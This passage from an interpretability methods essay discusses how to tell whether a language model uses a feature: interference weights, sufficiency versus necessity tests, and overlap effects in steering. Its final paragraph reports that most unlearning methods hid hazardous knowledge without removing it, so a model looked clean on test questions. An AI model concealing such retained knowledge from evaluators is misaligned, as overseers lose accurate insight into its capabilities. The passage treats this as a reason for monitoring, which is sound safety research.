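Connections in the weights aren't enough to establish use either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect list of features, the effective weights between them pass through the narrow residual stream and interfere. Two features can be strongly connected even if they never occur together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues therefore score separately how much a weight changes the output and whether the change helps.

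Changing the activations tests more directly whether the network uses a feature, but what the result shows depends on the kind of change. Engels and colleagues averaged out everything except the circle, so their experiment shows that the circle is sufficient for the answer. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about a hundred neurons is enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Deleting only the circle would test whether it is necessary, but could miss a feature that the model uses, because backup circuits may supply the same information.

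Overlap between features makes positive results harder to interpret. Adding t times a_i changes the reading of another feature by t(b_j · a_i), where b_j is that feature's probe. If the inner product is 0.1, pushing feature i to ten times its usual value shifts the other reading by a full unit, and the resulting behaviour may have nothing to do with feature i. This may partly explain why Hewitt's vector had different effects at different lengths. It is safer to vary a feature within the range it has on real inputs, try several sizes, and compare the effect with that of other directions of the same length.

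A negative result may hold only for the inputs tested. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. Such a model behaves as if the information were gone when given the test questions, but the information could affect its output again under other conditions. A feature that is recoverable but currently unused may therefore still be worth monitoring for safety.
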